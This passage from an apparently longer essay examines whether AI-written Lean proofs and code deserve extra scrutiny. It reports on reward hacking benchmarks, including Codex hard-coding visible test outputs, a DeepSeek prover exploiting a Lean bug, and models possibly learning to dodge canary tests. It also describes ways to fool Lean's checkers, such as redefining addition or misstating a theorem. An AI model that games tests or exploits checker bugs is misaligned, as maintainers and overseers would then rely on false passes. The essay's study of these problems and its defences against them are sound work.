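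Instructions made a much bigger difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's false-pass rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. It is hard to give GPT-5 a single false-pass rate when one paragraph of instructions can change it this much. A maintainer asking about the source of some code may learn more from the instructions the model received than from its name.

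These models date from 2025 and faced tasks with no honest solution, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary work contains a false pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used ordinary programming problems, in a setting that made cheating easy, and still found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that exercised one feature at a time, and their programs were then run on hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but hidden scores were often far lower, especially for big programs. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase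 in program size.

One of their runs is an example of blind selection. The task was to write a compiler for the C language, and an outer program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer program compared only the visible scores, so it chose the later version.

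The typical gap between visible and hidden test results never closed with more searching, and in several settings it widened. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, so reward hacking seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. That looks more like ordinary bad engineering than reward hacking, but someone who relied on the visible tests would be just as wrong about the program.

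In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. Gabor and colleagues, by contrast, found that hidden tests added little to detection once a language model had read the code for signs of cheating. The language model did very well in clear cases.

The habit has continued in models newer than those of 2025. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave newer models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects, in an environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model looked for the existing fix at some point instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Looking up a fix makes the task worthless as a test of ability, but it doesn't necessarily produce a false pass, because a copied fix can still be correct, which is what matters to a maintainer.

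### Does it matter whether the system meant to cheat?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in March 2026 that AI systems sometimes try to cheat by exploiting bugs. Joachim Breitner, who wrote a formally verified checker that the Lean community used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, seems to say the opposite in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026). In December 2026 he called the worry about agents secretly exploiting Lean bugs "theoretical". He had not yet seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

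The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Breitner reports only what he has seen himself, and only about Lean. His remark is about agents and comes in a discussion of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. The coding tests show that AI systems cheat without being asked to, but writing a table of expected outputs is much easier than finding a flaw in a proof checker.

DeepSeek's model is the awkward case because it used a Lean bug, apparently without being asked to. Breitner could reply that it was a prover that wrote out whole proofs, not an agent choosing a shortcut in the middle of a job, and that the faulty proofs never reached the kernel. It is harder to say whether the model "tried" to cheat, and people who studied the proofs closely changed their minds. In Jiang's thread, Jason Rute first described an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug, then apologised for being too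 sensationalist. Thomas Zhu at first thought much of it was coincidence, but concluded that the small model really had discovered and exploited the bug, because it used cardinals for no apparent reason. Rute later suggested that the model's reasoning might have treated the step as legitimate. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they had not seen that reasoning.

DeepSeek's model is probably evidence for de Moura's view if "try to cheat" covers any behaviour that training has reinforced because it fools the check. If the phrase means knowingly choosing a trick over a proof, the case is inconclusive and Breitner's observation stands. A clear record of an agent finding a Lean bug and deciding to use it, with no prompting, would show that the worry is no longer theoretical.

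None of this matters for the verdict on a single proof, because a proof with a hidden gap is equally worthless whether the gap came from a slip, a lucky draw or a plan. The person checking needs to know how $f$ will behave. Honest mistakes don't change in response to a better check, but a system that trains against the new check may find another hole. One comment under Rute's list says that routinely checking the assumptions behind each of DeepSeek's proofs would have exposed this exploit but might miss the next one.

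Timothy Chow distinguished three kinds of adversary in Rute's December 2025 thread on standards for Lean proofs. The first is a state with almost unlimited money and expertise that wants others to trust a strange new cryptographic design. The second is an AI model that means no harm but talks smoothly and is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs. The third is a person who refuses to admit a mistake. Chow thought it unrealistic to defend against all of them, so people should say which threat they have in mind. The AI model he describes can defeat a check without bad intentions if it is skilled and makes enough attempts.

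Intent could still matter if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. GasStationManager proposed mixing "canaries", statements known to be false, into the training problems. If a model "proves" one, the developers learn that the checker has a flaw. But if they discard every model that gets caught, they may be left with models that have learned to avoid the canaries. Rute raised the simpler problem that a language model may not seriously attempt an obviously false statement. Testing with canaries would then underestimate $f$ for plausible statements, even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything.

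### People search too

Defenders of source-neutral rules can reply that people also search until something passes. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one gives a positive result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%. If the researcher publishes only a positive result, readers are in the same position as someone who hears that a proof passed within 1,000 attempts. Mathematicians also select without meaning to. Many people attempt a famous conjecture, and colleagues hear mostly about the attempts that look convincing.

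Statisticians already have remedies for this that closely resemble those the search model implies. Researchers can report every analysis they ran, use a stricter threshold when they run many, or test the result on new data. None of these remedies depends on whether a person or a machine did the searching, so a person's best result out of 1,000 analyses deserves more suspicion than an AI system's only attempt.

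I think this reply is right about what the rule should require, but it leaves open what to assume when the author doesn't say.

DeepSeek's prover made up to 8,192 attempts per problem, which no person could do by hand. A reader who knows only that a proof came from an AI system might reasonably guess that it took a long search. That guess becomes less useful as people hand their own analyses to AI systems. Readers also have little need for it if they know how many attempts were made and whether the system was trained against the same check.

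## How far can a machine-checked proof be trusted when its author is not?

DeepSeek's small model got faulty proofs accepted without the kernel receiving them. A Lean proof can go wrong in several other ways and still appear to pass. The formal statement may differ from the theorem people care about, or the file may change what a familiar symbol means. The author may add an axiom, which Lean takes as true without proof. Code in the file may bypass the kernel, or the kernel itself may have a bug. Honest authors do misstate theorems, but they rarely run into the other problems by accident, so how much we should worry about those problems depends on how much we trust the author.

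### What a passing proof can get wrong

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this to weaken the requirement that the two primes add up to the target, so that 3 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks. This was the correct result, because the weakened statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

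An author can get a similar effect without changing the visible statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign between natural numbers mean multiplication, and the second states that 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it by calculation. Since 1 × 0 is 0, the proof is valid. The file compiles, Lean lists no unusual axioms, and a tool that rechecks the stored proof with the kernel finds nothing wrong. A user who asks Lean to display the theorem sees 1 + 0 = 0. The trick is easy to spot in a two-line file, but in a library of millions of lines the redefinition could be far from the theorem.

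Added axioms are easier to find. Lean's placeholder `sorry` can stand in for any missing proof, and people often use it for parts they haven't finished. Lean treats it as an axiom and warns about it in the theorem where it appears, but a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one can look complete.

Getting around the kernel takes more skill. Lean lets users add their own notation and proof methods by writing programs that run while it compiles a file. Such a program can also record a theorem that the kernel never checked, or tamper with the reader's copy of Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company had found a bug outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up text, while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Every stable version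 of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug.

### The checks in Lean's manual

In its section on validating proofs, The Lean Language Reference sets out four checks, from the everyday one to the strictest:

| Check | How it works | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | The editor shows that the kernel accepted the proof, given everything the file imports | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in proof-writing tools | Gaps in earlier theorems, added axioms |
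| List of axioms | Lean names every axiom the theorem depends on, however indirectly | Catches `sorry` and added axioms anywhere in the chain | Theorems that code recorded without the kernel |
| lean4checker | A separate program runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches most theorems that skipped the kernel | Changed notation, doctored files, a compromised computer |
| comparator | The tool builds the proof in isolation and compares it with a trusted statement | Catches changed definitions and malicious code | A misleading trusted statement, a bug that affects every kernel used |

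To use comparator, someone trustworthy writes a file, called the challenge, that states the theorem without proving it. The untrusted author supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data that cannot run as a program. It then checks that the two statements and all the definitions they depend on match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that each chosen kernel accepts the proof. Rute's theorem fails this test because the challenge uses ordinary addition. (In the same thread, he proposed a tool much like comparator and wanted its failures to cause as much alarm as a kernel bug.) Karazoupis's proof passes because the challenge itself was misleading.

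Lean's developers class AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Comparator is the check designed for malicious proofs, but in an earlier version of The Lean Language Reference the developers wrote that it should be needed only in high-risk cases, such as marketplaces for proofs and competitions with large prizes. So unreviewed AI proofs did not normally get this check. Comparator also used only the official kernel at the time.

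The current version mostly removes this mismatch. The developers now recommend comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and a "paranoid" mode with several independently written kernels when the proof is malicious. The sentence about high-risk cases remains, with "unaligned AI" added to its examples, so a reader can find support for either policy. The stricter advice seems the better guide because it is newer and is specifically about proofs that may be malicious.

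This rule depends on the proof's source, but an AI-made proof can leave the malicious class once somebody has reviewed it. That makes sense if the worry is that nobody knows what is in the file. People who write a Lean file by hand know whether they redefined addition, but someone who receives 100,000 lines from a model may not, even if the file isn't meant to deceive.

After comparator has accepted a proof, we are still assuming that the challenge is right, that the sandbox is secure, that comparator itself works, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that Lean's logic is consistent. Hales offers mathematicians some reassurance about the logic, citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Lean's logic is a form of type theory, and Werner showed how to translate a version of a closely related type theory into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite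 sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in the extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect. But Werner's result applies only to the logic, and a program that implements it can still have bugs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the formally verified proof checker Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker written in another programming language.

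De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but older versions had a different bug that made them accept what the disproof put there. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for about a week, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the disproof.

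On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. They warned in the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), that the bug worked even through comparator, and urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The evidence suggests that the model did not find the bug by itself while trying to settle the conjecture. It would matter a good deal if it had. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two formal-methods specialists, Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to promote the launch of his company, which uses Candle. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. De Moura does not describe what Kumar asked the model to do, but reports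 that Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence and could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. So a person probably knew that the proof relied on the bug, though it is less clear how much of the trick came from the model.

That makes the case poor evidence that AI systems cheat unasked, but good evidence of what one person with an AI system can do. It also weakens the argument for checking people's proofs less strictly, because Kumar is an expert in this field and his track record would have been a reason to believe him.

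### How much does a second checker help?

A second kernel protects strongly against honest mistakes if its weaknesses are unrelated to the first one's. But someone who knows a weakness in each kernel can try to build a proof that passes both, as the Collatz disproof did. The second kernel still helps, because that person has to find two bugs and make them work together.

Kernels can also share a bug. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same gap as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over that part of the design. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for a later version of Lean describe another false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, but Lean's developers believed that lean4lean did not have that bug.

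Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's developers rely too much on independent checkers. Two days after the Collatz report, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case where such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work when the first car breaks down. He would prefer a smaller kernel. In systems such as HOL Light, users derive complicated kinds of definition from a few basic principles, so a mistake in handling them cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles them directly, and one of them caused the Collatz bug.

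Paulson is probably right that a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs, but his claim about independent checkers needed qualifying within days. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to help Lean's developers search the kernel, and they found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from submitted proofs, but they show that a second checker can catch errors that the first misses.

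The August release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list twelve kernel repairs and improvements. Five fixed soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through, and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug. Only two of these six bugs affected people who used comparator, and running nanoda as well would have protected them. The others required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, or could not be exploited through comparator for other reasons. One of them was the bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records.

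Other proof assistants have soundness bugs too. One AI-aided search found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq) and none in Lean's official kernel. Other searches did find bugs in Lean's kernel, so a search that finds none is only weak evidence that a kernel is sound. A long list of fixes is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the software is bad or that skilled people have started looking for bugs.

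Max and Thomas, who wrote the post about the Collatz bug, have a $256 bet. Max predicts that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator but is flawed, and that experienced users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, bets against this. They agree that AI systems will try to cheat and that more kernel bugs will turn up. Max argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that an exploit could be almost arbitrarily well hidden.

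Thomas is relying on experts to detect false proofs. A false proof has to pass through comparator's plain exported file, which experts can safely load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways. For example, if someone writes out the false Collatz proof's faulty definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

This is a good argument about kernel bugs, but Max also wins if the flaw is a subtly wrong statement. Thomas admits he has said little about misleading statements in the trusted file. Using one looks like the easier way for Max to win, because no search for strange code will find a statement that is valid Lean but means the wrong thing.

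### Checkers that come with a proof

A test suite is a poor defence against bugs in a kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places nobody tested, because the developer never thought of the problem. The alternative is to prove that the checker never accepts a false theorem.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced two checkers of this kind in October. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This answers much of the worry about Lean's logic, at least for proofs that con-leche accepts. Con-leche also checks all of Mathlib in only about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

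A bug in Lean's compiler, the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, could still make con-leche go wrong. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to appear in Rust's compiler, so running both checkers gives better protection than running either alone.

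This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through, but the proof would have had to trigger that bug, by accident or by design, while Breitner was supervising the work. The arrangement also lets people trust a checker mostly written by an AI system without trusting the AI system, though they do have to trust the set theory, the statement of what "consistent" means, and whatever checked the proof.

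Breitner considers the worry about sneaky agents theoretical. His practical reason why this work became urgent in 2026 is that AI models had become very good at finding bugs. A dishonest person can use the same models to look for bugs, so the case for better kernels depends little on who wrote a given proof.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Writing on Xena on 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about Lean code before believing that it proves a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? Eight days later, Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis.

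The statement was unusually easy to settle. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. In ordinary notation it is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The zeta function has no value at $s = 1$ in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point. A number theorist can read this line and the definition of $\zeta$ it uses without looking at Alpöge's code.

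Other famous theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter.

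Compiling the code was mostly a question of hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders used their own machines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules, or separate files of code, compiled without errors on the day of the release. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. Compiling it would not have been enough on its own, because they used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that let Trail of Bits "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

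To check that the code proved the right statement, members of the community wrote a short file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte. So nobody had changed what $\zeta$ means, the way Rute's example changes the meaning of the plus sign.

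The remaining question was whether the proof was valid. The main theorem and four related ones used only Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every module. Nanoda accepted the full exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche did so in just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted 175,182 modules at first. The other five exceeded its limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche did, and by the next day the communities had reported that con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the proof. All these export checks used plain data, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them.

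Claude worked with Alpöge on the proof and was also involved in checking it, because it had written con-leche and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. Someone who distrusts everything Claude has written can ignore con-leche and con-ron and rely on the official kernel and nanoda, though neither has been proved correct. Many people also ran the checks separately, so the result doesn't depend on Sutherland's setup. If only the official kernel and nanoda had been available, the evidence would still have been strong, but the history of shared bugs would have been more worrying.

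### The theorem and the written argument

None of this would show whether an accompanying written proof was correct. That question did not come up for Alpöge, who published no readable proof, but it did for OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it also released a Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

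As in the dispute between Ringer and Tanswell and Berg, it matters whether an AI system is proving a statement people have already settled or translating a whole text faithfully. In the first task, the system can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a mistake in the written proof may disappear.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text, and we shouldn't expect an automatic way to certify written mathematics in general. But we can still tell that many particular programs stop, and a careful reader can still compare one paper with its Lean version.

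A reader who only wants to use the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, provided the statement is right, but one who wants to use a method from the paper needs someone to check the paper.

### Was it because an AI made it?

Very few Lean proofs get as much attention as Alpöge's did. The effort in November seems to have come mainly from the fame of the theorem. If AI authorship were the main reason, other AI-made proofs should have received similar treatment, but when Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the papers in OpenAI's release of the month before. I suspect that a stranger who claimed to have written 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis by hand would have faced at least as much checking and more disbelief.

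The library's size explains the borrowed servers and the long computations. It also meant that nobody could read the code in a day to look for tricks, which made the exported file and the match with Mathlib's statement more important. AI authorship made such a large library possible, and it also meant that there might be no person who knew what every part did. A human team could produce a library that no single member has read in full, but at least one person, its author, would normally have read each part.

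People argued for using several checkers before the current wave of AI proofs. In 2024, *Lean4Lean* called for independent checkers to restore confidence in Lean, because of the way kernel bugs arise. In January of that year, Mathlib maintainers were already discussing whether to run several checkers on it, although humans had written nearly all of its code.

There is now little reason to exempt a human-written library from the automatic checks. They take minutes or hours of computer time, and the Collatz case shows that a human name on a proof does not make it trustworthy. De Moura advises people to run the paranoid mode on their own projects, whoever wrote them. In 2025 Bailey objected to Rute's proposal, saying that running everything through the kernel again would take too long for training AI systems or grading large numbers of exercises. Faster checkers have weakened this objection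 for libraries the size of Mathlib.

People with very large libraries of proofs may have to choose what to check most thoroughly. De Moura mentions a library of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running external checkers won't work at that scale. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman, who launched a project to formalise all known mathematics, asks people to imagine a trillion lines. Lean's developers are working on ways to check only what has changed. Until those exist, it would make more sense to start with the theorems that many others depend on than with those an AI system wrote.

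Reading statements and definitions is harder to extend to everyone, because people have to do it. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, and its more than 700 contributors have established a practice of reviewing them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. That is good evidence against some mistakes, such as accidentally leaving a group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list, an entry that doesn't belong there would not stop the proof.

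A specialist in finite groups who wrote the same 5,600 lines by hand would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind and could explain each definition. A reader with little time could reasonably read Tau Ceti's version first. But a kernel would also accept a wrong definition from the specialist, so someone other than the author should read the specialist's version too.

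## Is AI-written code that passes tests and review worse than human code?

Most software never gets a check as strict as Lean's kernel, so knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a change could still help predict whether it will fail after reviewers have accepted it. A rule that treats AI code differently needs evidence that accepted AI changes fail more often than accepted human ones, or in different ways. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some weak evidence of this, but on several measures AI agents differ more from each other than from people.

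To answer this question, we need to count the faults people find after code is merged into the program. Arguments about it often confuse that count with the number of faults in a model's output before anyone has selected or corrected it, or with how often maintainers reject AI pull requests. Neither of those measures faults in code that has passed tests and review.

### Faults in raw model output

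*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI code was simpler, more repetitive and had fewer maintainability problems, but it contained more unused constructs and more high-risk security vulnerabilities.

Results like these depend on what the tools count as a defect. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic code analysers over human and AI samples. In Python, the analysers flagged 55% of the human samples and 62% of those from the AI model Qwen, but ChatGPT's code had fewer defects in total than the human code. More than half of the findings in human Python concerned the interfaces between parts of a program. The paper notes that the flagged practices are often intentional in open-source projects, so a flag does not always indicate a fault.

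These studies measure the base rate $b$, before any check, which matters to someone who plans to run a model's output without reading it. But a reviewer usually receives code only after a person or the agent itself has run the tests and thrown away the attempts that failed.

### Rejected pull requests

Much of the research on AI pull requests uses a single dataset, AIDev. It collects changes that five agents proposed up to the summer of 2025 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 of these with 4,027 human pull requests:

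| Author | Share merged | Followed by a revert within 90 days of merging | Median changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Human | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Maintainers merged a much smaller share of Copilot's pull requests than of people's, but the merged Copilot ones were later reverted (undone) about as often as the merged human ones. So a low acceptance rate doesn't imply that the accepted work is bad.

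Maintainers also reject changes for reasons other than faults, as they did with the Matplotlib agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear agent failures. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) modelled the outcomes of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most for both human and agent work.

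Acceptance can be just as uninformative. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that maintainers merged 57% of agents' performance improvements and 65% of people's. The median merged change took about two minutes to merge if it came from an agent and 2.65 hours if it came from a person. Two minutes is too short for a careful review, though some of the reading may have happened earlier. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab explain in *Will It Survive?* (2026) that a developer who uses Codex starts the task and reviews the result before opening a pull request. That could account for much of Codex's high acceptance rate, because developers would discard its worst attempts before they reached the dataset.

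### Faults found after merging

The best evidence against AI code comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later bug fix in the same repository (the project's store of code) that edited one of the same files within 30 days. A language model, which they checked against human judgements, then decided whether the later change fixed a bug that the earlier one had introduced. Over the same period, a verified fix followed 74 of 2,012 merged pull requests from AI agents (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 from humans (2.34%), a difference of roughly one extra fix for every 75 merged. Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

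Some of these fixes may have completed unfinished work rather than corrected faults that a reviewer missed. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent merges. A later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), examined 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own merged code, and 14 of them continued the original job or a series of similar ones. A developer who can ask an agent for more changes at any time may merge a first version sooner.

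Measured revert rates are lower than the human rate for some agents and higher for others. In Kraishan's data, Codex's rate was about half the human rate, Devin's was somewhat higher than the human rate, and the other three agents' rates didn't differ reliably from it. But Kraishan counted any revert-style commit (a commit is a single saved change) that touched the pull request's most-changed file, so some of those reverts probably undid something else. Most of the agent pull requests also came from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample, which makes Codex's low rate hard to interpret. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, and OpenHands's commits 34% more often.

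*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used SZZ, a standard method that traces the lines corrected by a bug fix back to the change that introduced them. Agent pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain a change that led to a bug. But SZZ needs a list of bug fixes, and this study found them by searching commit messages for keywords. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested their own keyword rules against 618 human labels of why a commit was made, and found only modest agreement. Their rules also produced a difference between Devin's code and human code that none of three language models confirmed.

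Two papers by the same team track lines of code in 215 repositories from the merge until someone changes them. In the first, which tracked 648,959 lines, agent code was not changed sooner than human code. A surviving agent line was about 17% less likely than a surviving human line to be changed at any given moment when each pull request was weighted equally, but there was no significant difference when each line was.

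The second paper reports 88 versions of the analysis. For Copilot and the other agents that a developer supervises, nearly every version found that their code lasts longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. Of 22 versions that compared code across repositories, 15 showed Devin's code changing sooner, but only 3 did so after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. After correction for classification errors, about one in four modifications fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

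This doesn't necessarily contradict Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. A few extra agent changes could need a quick repair without much effect on how long the average line lasts. Code may also survive because nobody uses it, so long-lived code isn't always good code.

All the AIDev studies describe agents from the first seven months of 2025 or earlier, and they share much of their data, so they aren't independent replications. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company, up to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's AI label. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

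That measure counts changes that undo earlier work, but it doesn't record whether AI wrote the work being undone. Still, if AI-written changes failed much more often, the total should rise as AI goes from writing almost none of the changes to writing most of them. He and colleagues also checked what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. This comparison helps because busy developers open more changes of every kind.

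Less reassuringly, He and colleagues found that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold by April 2026, while pull requests of all kinds had grown 1.8-fold. They had no records of the bugs themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI code. Their results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but are compatible with a modest rise in faults.

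### Security flaws

AI-written code looks less secure than human code in studies of raw output, but more secure in a study of pull requests. In an early laboratory study by Pearce and colleagues, about 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, and a larger comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues found AI-written code less secure than human code. But Kraishan found warning signs of security flaws in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, and passwords or keys written directly into the code in 0.9% and 2.2% respectively.

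Claude Code was the exception, with warning signs in 9.5% of its pull requests, but its typical change was more than nine times as long as a person's. Kraishan searched the text for patterns, a method that cannot confirm that a flaw is exploitable and misses flaws that depend on context, such as a missing permission check. The sample also included pull requests that maintainers never merged. Agents may well be good at avoiding the best-known bad patterns but no better than people at avoiding other flaws.

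### How much review had the code already had?

If reviewers had spent twice as long on AI code as on human code, equal fault rates after merging would not be a reason to review both equally from now on, because the extra review might be why the rates are equal.

At first sight, AI code gets very little human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. AI systems alone had reviewed another 22.7%, leaving 15.9% with any visible human involvement. But in repositories that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The low overall figure therefore seems to come mostly from the projects in which agents work. (A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.)

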